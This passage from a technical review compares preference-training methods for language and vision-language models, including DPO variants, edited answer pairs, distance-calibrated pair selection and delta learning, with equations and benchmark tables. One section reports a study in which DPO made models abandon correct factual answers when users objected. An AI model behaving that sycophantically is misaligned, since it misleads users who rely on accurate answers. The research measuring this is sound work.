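$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

APO-zero is designed to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. It suits data in which the chosen answers are better than the model's own. APO-down is designed to lower both probabilities, but to lower the rejected answer's more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

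The gradients show how this works. Let $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $z = 0$ and falls towards zero on either side. Up to a common factor of $\beta$, APO-zero pushes the chosen log-probability up with force $\delta(\beta\rho(y_w))$ and the rejected one down with force $\delta(\beta\rho(y_l))$. The table compares these forces at the start of training and at a later point, where the chosen answer's probability is unchanged but the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 20, an average of 0.05 per token for a 400-token answer. As in the experiment, $\beta$ is 0.1.

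| Loss | Chosen, start | Rejected, start | Chosen, later | Rejected, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| APO-zero | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

On the first training step, DPO and APO-zero update the model in the same direction, so APO-zero offers no immediate protection against likelihood displacement. Later, DPO's upward push on the chosen answer's probability weakens as the margin grows, while APO-zero's stays strong until that probability has changed a lot.

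When the two answers in an edited pair share an opening, the words in that opening receive the sum of the two pushes. Under DPO this sum is always zero. Under APO-zero it is +0.15 at the later point, so training reinforces the words the reviser left unchanged. Under APO-down it is −0.25 at both points, so training suppresses those words. APO-down is therefore a poor match for careful corrections, however small.

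D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the answers in 100 held-out pairs from each set. Both answers ended up most probable under APO-zero and least probable under APO-down. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and like APO-down for the rest of training.

### Benchmark results

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from older benchmarks. Model rankings on it correlate closely with those on Chatbot Arena. On the June 2024 version, which has 988 questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% before further training, and GPT-4-turbo scored about 17 points higher.

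The researchers trained the policy for 18 epochs, or passes through the data, with each combination of dataset and loss, and tested it after every epoch. The table gives the change in points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the mean over all 18 in brackets. KTO-pair is another loss that treats the two answers separately, measuring each against the policy's overall drift from the reference model. SFT uses only the chosen answers.

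| Loss | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 (−1.68) | 4.00 (0.56) | 1.10 (−0.74) | −5.00 (−6.94) |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 (0.79) | 2.45 (−0.51) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.20 (−5.21) |
| SFT | 0.95 (−1.63) | 0.65 (−0.91) | −1.95 (−1.63) | 2.45 (0.49) |
| APO-zero | 7.65 (2.93) | 4.65 (0.02) | 0.80 (−1.99) | −1.70 (−2.72) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | 3.65 (1.60) | 2.70 (0.64) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

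(These figures come from the 2025 journal version, which corrects the SFT result for CLAIR. One error remains: for SFT on the off-policy set, the best checkpoint can't be lower than the mean.)

CLAIR with APO-zero gained 7.65 points at its best checkpoint, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The largest gain from the on-policy judge set was 4.65 points. Stronger Preferred did badly with every loss except SFT. Under DPO, even its best checkpoint scored 5.00 points below the untrained policy.

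The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of data. Under plain DPO, training on CLAIR pairs lowered the mean score by 1.68 points, while training on on-policy pairs raised it by 0.56. The revisions did better only with losses that treat the two answers separately and raise the probability of the chosen one.

The theory behind APO predicted some of these results. The chosen answers in CLAIR are better than the policy's own, and APO-zero beat APO-down by a wide margin there. The chosen answers in the off-policy set are mostly worse than the policy's own, and APO-down did best. The on-policy result is less clear, because APO-zero had the best single checkpoint but APO-down had the higher mean. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count it as a success for APO-zero.

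### Measuring the revisions

If small contrasts explain CLAIR's advantage, the two answers in each of its pairs should be much more alike than those in the other pairs. The researchers measured this with Jaccard similarity, given here as a percentage, and edit distance in characters.

| Set | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | 39.1 | 1,258 |
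| Off-policy judge | 18.1 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.4 | 1,607 |

CLAIR has the closest pairs on both measures, but its revisions still change a lot of text. The average edit distance is 1,108 characters, or roughly 180 English words. That is about half the length of the longest answer training could use, since training used at most 512 tokens (about 2,000 characters) of each answer.

CLAIR's edit distance is also only 12% lower than that of the on-policy pairs, whose answers Llama wrote independently. Two samples from one policy tend to use similar words, and GPT-4-turbo evidently rewrote more than its instructions suggest. Such a small difference in wording can hardly account for a three-point difference in best score. The score difference more likely arose because a stronger model improved CLAIR's chosen answers, while in the on-policy set GPT-4-turbo could only choose between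 two answers of similar quality.

These overlap measures do not separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Two on-policy samples might differ mostly at random, while most of GPT-4-turbo's changes might be improvements. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues hold that most of the differences in CLAIR are relevant to performance. That may be true, but the overlap figures cannot confirm it because they do not measure the quality of the changes.

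### Contrast and distance from the policy

The evidence that contrast matters therefore comes mainly from Stronger Preferred, whose pairs are further apart than CLAIR's. But its chosen answers are also further from the policy, because GPT-4-turbo wrote them from scratch, while CLAIR's revisions keep some of Llama's phrasing. This distribution shift might have caused the worse results, with contrast playing little part.

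The SFT results count against the simplest version of this explanation. SFT on the fresh GPT-4-turbo answers alone raised the mean score by 0.49 points, while DPO on the same answers paired with Llama's lowered it by 6.94. The chosen answers were equally far from the policy in both cases, so their distance can't be the whole cause. The score fell when the loss contrasted them with Llama's own samples. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that the probabilities of held-out answers changed in very similar ways during training on CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, with chosen answers starting out unlikely in both.

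The token-by-token analysis suggests how distance and contrast might combine. If the two answers don't overlap, DPO lowers the probability of even the correct words in the policy's sample. In CLAIR, the reviser copies some of those words into the chosen answer, which offsets part of the decrease. In the on-policy set, the chosen answer is typical of the policy, which offsets much of it. In Stronger Preferred, the chosen answer is neither a revision of the sample nor typical of the policy, so it offsets little of the decrease.

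Its labels are also unusually easy to predict. GPT-4-turbo always wrote the chosen answer and Llama always wrote the rejected one, so the model being trained can reduce the loss by learning any habit that distinguishes the two. *AIR* (2025) describes a fairer mixture. For each instruction, the researchers took one answer from the policy, an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, and paired it with each of four answers from other models. Annotation scores determined the ranking, so the policy's own answer could be ranked higher. Training on these pairs gave results 2.56 points better than training on only the policy's answers and 1.38 points better than training on only the other models' answers. Pairing a policy's samples with text from elsewhere is evidently not harmful in itself.

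A test that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran for a different purpose provides stronger evidence for contrast. They split each pair into two training examples, one to encourage and one to discourage, and trained on them with an unpaired form of APO-zero. The APO-zero loss is a sum of one term for each answer, so splitting a pair leaves it unchanged. Splitting mainly affects whether the two answers reach the model in the same update.

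Splitting the pairs turned CLAIR's mean gain of 2.93 points into a mean loss of 1.49, but increased the mean gain for on-policy pairs from 0.02 to 1.31. This would be expected if edited pairs depend on their shared words cancelling within an update. The evidence is thin because each result comes from a single training run, and splitting the pairs may also have doubled the number of updates per epoch.

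A cleaner experiment would include pairs of answers that are close to each other but far from the policy, such as a GPT-4-turbo answer and a lightly damaged copy of it. If training on these pairs worked as well as CLAIR, contrast would be the better explanation, but if it failed, closeness to the policy would matter more.

### Noise and the choice of checkpoint

The figure of 7.65 points describes the best of 18 checkpoints, and the researchers picked the best one using the same questions that produced the score. Picking the maximum favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Among 18 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The scores in the CLAIR run with APO-zero had a standard deviation of 1.98 points, so selection alone could account for about 3.6 of the 7.65. (Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so this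 is only a rough guide.)

The number of questions also limits precision. A score near 45% on 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the best CLAIR and on-policy checkpoints were 3.0 points apart. The researchers repeated the test on the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, which has different questions, and on AlpacaEval 2, with the usual correction for length.

| Set and loss | June best | June mean | August best | August mean | AlpacaEval 2 |
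|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR, APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | 5.08 |
| CLAIR, DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 | 2.65 |
| On-policy, APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 | 5.51 |
| On-policy, APO-down | 3.65 | 1.60 | 4.25 | 3.06 | 7.63 |
| On-policy, DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 2.71 | 4.98 |
| Stronger Preferred, SFT | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 | 6.99 |

On the August questions, CLAIR's lead at the best checkpoint shrank to 0.60 points, and its deficit under DPO disappeared. The means are a steadier comparison, and there CLAIR with APO-zero beat the best on-policy result in the table by 1.33 points on both versions. That is good evidence of a real advantage, though one much smaller than the headline figure. On-policy pairs had a mean gain of 3.92 points in August with the unpaired form of APO-zero, which is not in the table. Including that result would cut CLAIR's August lead to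 0.47 points.

Contextual AI, where several of the researchers worked, advertised that combining CLAIR and APO roughly doubled the gain from conventional methods. That matches the results for the best June checkpoints, which gained 7.65 points, compared with 4.00 for DPO on on-policy pairs. In August, the gains in the same comparison were 5.95 and 5.20 points, a ratio of 1.14.

The on-policy pairs did better on AlpacaEval 2. Training on them with APO-down raised the model's win rate by 7.63 points, against 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers. They also warn that AlpacaEval 2's length correction can fail when a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's. That could explain the high score for SFT on Stronger Preferred, which made answers 1,883 characters longer. It does not explain the on-policy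 result, since APO-down lengthened answers by 386 characters, less than the 520 for CLAIR with APO-zero. AlpacaEval 2 is expensive, so the researchers ran it only on the two checkpoints from each run that scored best on MixEval-Hard.

The gains were also uneven across subjects. TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, supplied 267 of the June questions, and the best CLAIR model's score on them rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. This accounts for about 4 of the 7.65 points. MMLU, which tests academic subjects, supplied another 231, and the same model's score on those fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Training probably changed how Llama answers more than it taught Llama new trivia facts, because the revised answers were to unrelated prompts. For instance, it may have made Llama more likely to state a fact it had already partly learned.

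### Later use of CLAIR and APO

Developers have since adopted both methods, usually separately and in altered form. The software company Argilla added CLAIR to distilabel, its library for producing training data, and APO is available in TRL, a widely used training library.

The best-documented use of CLAIR is in LFM2, a family of small open models from Liquid AI. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the team sampled five answers to each prompt from the policy after SFT and added any answers already in the dataset. A panel of language models scored the answers. The team used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, favoring the policy's own samples in ties. For prompts that test instruction following, the team then used CLAIR to improve the chosen answer.

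The original CLAIR method revised the rejected answer, so the two texts in a pair had a common source. The LFM2 team instead revised the winning answer and used a different sample as the rejected one, which makes the contrast larger. This resembles the Llama 3 recipe, in which annotators improved an answer that had already won. The LFM2 model with 2.6 billion parameters scored 79.56% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 71.43% for Llama-3.2-3B. The *LFM2 Technical Report* presents the family's instruction-following scores as evidence for CLAIR, but the models in this comparison differ in architecture and in nearly all of their training.

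APO has also proved useful on pairs that contain no revised answers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with APO on pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B and whose rejected answers came from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that APO-zero raised IFEval scores by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model and, of the losses the team tried, gave the best overall results outside instruction following.

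Like the pairs in Stronger Preferred, where APO-zero lowered scores, these pairs contain answers from two models of very different strength, and nothing keeps the wording similar. But SmolLM3's own samples never appeared as rejected answers, so the loss did not directly lower their probability. SmolLM3 had only been through SFT, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a finished chat model with more ability that further training could damage. The team also trained SmolLM3 for one epoch instead of 18. The reason for the different outcome is unclear, but the SmolLM3 results show that a preference pair can be useful even when its two answers differ greatly.

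All of these projects used a model considerably stronger than the policy, which the developer of a leading model doesn't have. None repeated the comparison of four datasets on a newer policy or varied how much the reviser changed. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of revision is unknown, since a heavier revision can improve an answer more but also changes more of the text. They suggest building several versions of the CLAIR dataset with increasingly heavy revisions and training on each.

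## Measuring how far apart two answers should be

Edit distance alone is a poor guide to how much a reviser should change, because it counts a corrected fact and a swapped synonym equally. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) proposed the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which divides the improvement from one answer to another by how much the two differ. The score is high when a small change improves quality a lot.

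### The distance-calibrated reward margin

For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is a reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected answer, and $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the two answers in tokens. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If the two scores are equal, DCRM is zero.

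Suppose the policy gives the rejected answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a probability of 0.40. The table compares the one-word correction, which has a probability of 0.10, with a fresh answer, which has a probability of one in a million. The reward margins are invented, and the fresh answer gets the larger margin because it is more informative.

| Chosen answer | Reward margin | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM |
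|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 0.04 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.0030 |
| Canberra has been the seat of federal government since 1927. | 0.08 | 8 | 12.90 | 0.0009 |

The edit scores three times as high, although its reward margin is half as large. The numerator can't exceed 0.5, so two long answers with a combined distance of 460 can't score above about 0.001, however good the chosen one is. DCRM therefore strongly favours small edits and short answers.

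It also penalises improbable corrections. If the policy had given "Canberra" a one-in-a-million chance at that position, the edit's score would have dropped to 0.0007. But $p_\Delta$ compares the two answers only with each other, so two answers that are equally unlikely under the policy count as close. A high DCRM therefore does not rule out distribution shift.

### How well the score predicts results

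Huang and Goyal built several datasets from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used DPO to train three small chat models on them. Where both answers came from one model, they sampled five and paired the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.57% before training:

| Source of the two answers | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM × 100,000 | Win rate |
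|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.36% |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 92 | 2.87 | 15.89% |
| Both from Mistral-7B | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.49% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, ranked by reward | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.13% |
| The same answers, with Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.26% |

The last two rows contain the same answers with different labels. Always choosing Gemma's answer taught the policy Gemma's style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks. Without the length correction, the win rate fell below the untrained model's.

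Across the trained models, the correlation between DCRM and the change in win rate was 0.59, so DCRM accounts for about a third of the variation. This correlation was slightly stronger than those of its parts, which were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward margin. On two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, DCRM's correlations were 0.49 and 0.20.

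In one exception, the data with the lower DCRM gave the higher win rate. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 22.80% when trained on its own samples (DCRM 7.53 in the table's units) and 27.81% when trained on samples from the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct (DCRM 3.81). This may be because DCRM does not measure how good the chosen answer is in absolute terms, and the larger model's answers were probably better.

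None of these datasets contained edited answers, so the correlation also comes entirely from pairs that differ by hundreds of tokens. It is therefore weak evidence about corrections of one or two words.

### Selecting pairs by DCRM

A developer who already has several answers to each prompt can pick the pair with the highest DCRM. Huang and Goyal tried this with the five samples from each policy. For Llama-3.2-1B, this selection cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and raised the win rate from 22.80% to 24.77%. For LLaMA-2-7B, the win rate rose by only 0.05 points, perhaps because its samples were already similar.

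The largest improvement was on the mixed Gemma and Mistral answers, where Llama-3.2-1B rose from 20.01% to 24.53%. But the original pairs used one sample from each model, while the selection method could choose among several. Selecting from the larger pool by reward margin alone gave 21.72%, so the distance terms added about 2.8 of the 4.5 points.

Selecting for closeness alone worked badly. Dropping the reward margin from the formula and picking the closest pair of LLaMA-2-7B samples gave a win rate of 14.81%, compared with 22.41% for the full formula. Dropping edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.04% but lowered the Arena-Hard score. Two samples can be close because neither improves on the other, which is less likely when one is a competent revision of the other.

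### Rewriting the losing answer

Selection can only use existing answers, but *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) creates closer pairs by rewriting. Its method, BMC, starts with an ordinary preference pair and asks GPT-4 to improve the losing answer with as few changes as possible, using the winning answer as a guide. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen one, and the original losing answer stays as the rejected one. For example, if the losing answer says Australia's capital is Sydney and the winning answer gives a history of Canberra, GPT-4 can replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" and keep the rest of the losing answer's sentence.

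BMC then gives extra weight to the changed tokens. It multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight, which is 1 for shared tokens and

$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\right)$$

for changed ones. The cap $\delta$ was between 2 and 3 in the main experiments. With $\delta = 3$, "Canberra" at probability 0.125 gets a weight of 4, because 1/0.125 exceeds the cap. "Sydney" at probability 0.5 gets a weight of 3. In wrong phrases of several tokens, the researchers found that the policy usually gave the first token a low probability and the later ones higher probabilities, since they follow naturally from the first. The formula therefore penalises the start of a mistake most heavily.

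For question answering and mathematics, the policy was a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the rejected answers were its own, and the guides were reference solutions. The chat experiments used UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 revised other models' answers in those. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the other two give average accuracy.

| Training | Questions | Mathematics | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B |
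|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| DPO on original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| DPO on rewritten pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Token weights on original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Token weights on rewritten pairs | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 |

Rewriting helped more than token weighting in every column, and combining the two worked best. The chat gains depend partly on the length correction. Training Llama 3 with DPO on rewritten pairs shortened its answers by about a quarter, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%.

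### Separating closeness from improvement

Jiang and colleagues also divided the UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained Llama 3 8B on each group. With the original pairs, DPO worked best at moderate distances. The win rate was 7.68% for the closest group (average distance 0.57), 10.50% for the third (0.73), and 7.91% for the most distant (0.95).

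Rewriting brought the third group's average edit distance down to 0.56, almost the same as the closest group's before rewriting, but its win rate was nearly five points higher, at 12.54%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups have different prompts, but it suggests that GPT-4's improvements mattered more than closeness. An average distance of 0.56 is also much larger than a light correction would produce.

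Another test kept the winning answer as the chosen one and had GPT-4 damage a copy of it to serve as the rejected answer, using the losing answer as a guide to what mistakes to make. Compared with training on the original pairs with token weights, this raised question-answering accuracy from 62.5% to 64.6% and the Llama 3 chat win rate from 17.7% to 18.9%, but left mathematics almost unchanged. Improving the losing answer instead gave larger gains on all three. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes, which may explain part of the difference. The rest may be because the chosen answers are better when GPT-4 writes them.

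Shared text between the two answers is not enough by itself. When each losing answer started with the beginning of the winning answer and the policy wrote the rest, DPO did slightly worse than on the original pairs.

### The case for better chosen answers

Some researchers think the quality of the chosen answer matters most. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes discarding pairs whose chosen answer is poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the idea more directly on the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. A reward model ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers varied one side of the pair at a time. When they always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best answer, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever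 answer they rejected.

A further experiment used datasets with matched reward gaps but different levels of quality. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

The rejected answer's source may matter more than its score. Mixing in 10% on-policy data, without changing the average quality of the chosen answers, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. Widening the gap between the two answers had a much smaller effect. Editing the policy's own answers supplies on-policy data automatically.

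The theory in the same paper gives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so small differences have large effects. An answer that is 7% more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones roughly doubles in weight, and one that is twice as common has its weight multiplied by about 1,000. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses a related result to argue that developers should aim for neither the largest gap nor the smallest difference. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, the ideal rejected answers are those whose contrast with the chosen ones encodes exactly the change the developer wants.

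Edited pairs break the independence assumption, since the chosen answer depends on the rejected one. Even so, if the rejected answers are fresh samples from the current policy, lowering their log-probability has no effect on average at the first step, because the gradients cancel across samples. DPO's first step therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as SFT on the chosen answers. In the experiments, DPO with freshly sampled rejected answers reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8% for SFT.

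On average, DPO's first step on edited pairs therefore matches SFT on all the policy's answers after correction. Subtracting the original answer mainly removes noise from the words the reviser kept. On this account, the edit makes learning more efficient, but the corrected text determines what the policy learns.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can improve by training on answers worse than its own, so the chosen answers don't set a ceiling. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two weak answers, the delta, can teach a stronger model something that neither answer would teach alone.

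The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, as the model kept adding headings until nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the preference labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it from the original 5.9.

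In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, the same starting point as in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which scored 11.4 points below the policy, still produced a gain of 2.1 points when paired with rejected answers from a 0.5B model.

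A proof for a simple classifier shows how this can happen. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match a perfect classifier, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Training can help if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.072, so learning works if $n$ is below 0.09. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors rarely line up, and $n$ is usually close to zero. Errors that both teachers share cancel out, much as the shared opening of an edited pair does.

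Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were roughly as good as the policy's own, and made little difference after that.

This is hard to reconcile with the gains of 7 to 9 points in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. The two findings could both be true if the poorer chosen answers in that study were worse than the policy's own answers, and if even its narrow gaps between chosen and rejected answers were wide enough. The two studies used different quality scales, so their published averages don't show whether this was the case.

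A positive gap between the two answers also doesn't always improve the policy. Pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse, and the probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than the policy's own. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, make the same objection to relative rewards in general and train on each answer's absolute reward instead.

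Developers have since used delta learning in larger projects. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open reasoning models trained, like SmolLM3, to prefer answers from Qwen3-32B over answers from Qwen3-0.6B. More SFT on the Qwen3-32B answers made the models worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 57.6% to 62.7%. Its instruction-following scores fell by about two points. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its parts) on the same pairs. DPO lowered accuracy below the SFT model's until the team turned off the mechanisms that balance work between those parts.

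### Unintended differences between two models

Two models differ consistently in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct factual answer when a user objected. For the version of Olmo 3 7B without long reasoning, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels of those pairs produced 0.6%.

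The individual pairs showed little sign of the problem. Chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, and removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method flagged as most responsible did not reduce the effect. But Qwen3-32B gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave way.

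An edited pair leaves less room for such traits, because the reviser copies much of the original. The risk remains if one model makes all the edits, since its habits may still affect which words it changes and what it writes instead. Blank and colleagues did not test edited pairs.

### The ceiling on a small edit

A competent correction of the policy's own answer starts at the policy's level of quality, so it should normally meet the threshold that Geng and colleagues found. The size of the improvement is less certain. Most light edits fix smaller faults than naming the wrong capital city, and a reviser who may change only a few words can't reorganise a confused explanation or add a missing argument.

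Editing the best of several samples allows a better final answer without a heavier edit. If the developer uses the unedited sample as the rejected answer, the two answers differ only by the edit, but DPO then trains the model away from a fairly good answer. Rejecting a worse sample instead, as the LFM2 team did, avoids this, but the two answers then also differ in irrelevant ways. Geng and colleagues suggest collecting light human edits of weak model outputs as a source of deltas, but leave the experiment to future work.

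## Corrected image descriptions and the model's own distribution

Vision-language models, which take an image as well as text, often describe things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. For example, many of them mention a person when shown an empty street. Changing a few words can usually fix such an error, and researchers have tried having people, stronger models and the describing model itself make the correction. Their experiments help to show whether it matters who writes a correction, and whether a correction works better when the model being trained was already likely to produce it.

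### Human corrections in RLHF-V

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct only the wrong segments in about 1,400 answers by Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

The researchers describe the difference between a better and a worse answer as a sum of three parts: the behaviour people want, shallow habits that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Corrections are meant to isolate the behaviour people want. They also supply the right answer and spare annotators from ranking two answers with different mistakes.

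To concentrate training on the corrected segments, Yu, Yao and colleagues replaced each answer's log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\Big]$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it, $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. If 8 tokens out of 64 are in corrected segments, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to 42%. (A later method, in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025), applies the loss to the hallucinated target only.)

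In a human evaluation on 146 prompts, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative reduction of 34.8%. But the training recipe also included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of image questions with human-written answers, so the table lists the steps separately.

| Training | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 74.7% | 33.6% |
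| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| VQAv2, then plain DPO on corrections | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| VQAv2, then weighted DPO on corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% |

VQAv2 accounts for half of the overall improvement but none of the improvement on objects, which came from the corrections. The weighted loss added little. Its score was two points higher than plain DPO's, a difference of three answers out of 146, and it did better on positions but worse on numbers.

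On Object HalBench, a test that asks for detailed descriptions of images with labelled objects, the full recipe also reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 50.5% to 12.2%. Most later work reports this share, which is called CHAIR-S.

Yu, Yao and colleagues also trained Muffin on 2,200 ranked pairs that another team had collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Muffin reached about the same hallucination rate with only 200 corrected answers. The corrections were evidently more efficient, but the ranked answers presumably came from the other team's model and so were also less typical of Muffin's writing.

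Training Muffin on corrections of its own answers lowered the share of its answers containing any hallucination from 65.1% to 55.5%, a relative drop of about 15%. Training LLaVA, a different model, on the same corrections lowered its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms. A model may therefore gain more from corrections of its own mistakes, although these two models also differ in other ways.

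### The argument that DPO cannot learn unlikely corrections

Yang and colleagues argue that in methods like RLHF-V, an expert's correction is often so unlikely under the policy that DPO cannot learn it. They sort earlier work into methods that insert errors into good descriptions, methods in which an expert corrects the model's output, and methods that pair two of the model's own samples.

In their own tests of published versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version trained on the model's own samples did best. The model had a CHAIR-S of 55.7% before this training, and RLAIF-V, which uses pairs of the model's samples, lowered it to 16.0%. POVID, which inserts errors, lowered it only to 50.7%, and HA-DPO, which uses corrections by GPT-4, lowered it to 54.0%. But RLAIF-V also retrains over several rounds with new samples, and HA-DPO had fewer than half as many pairs, so these figures do not isolate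 the effect of how likely the training text was under the model.

The theoretical argument concerns the charge for straying from the reference model, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

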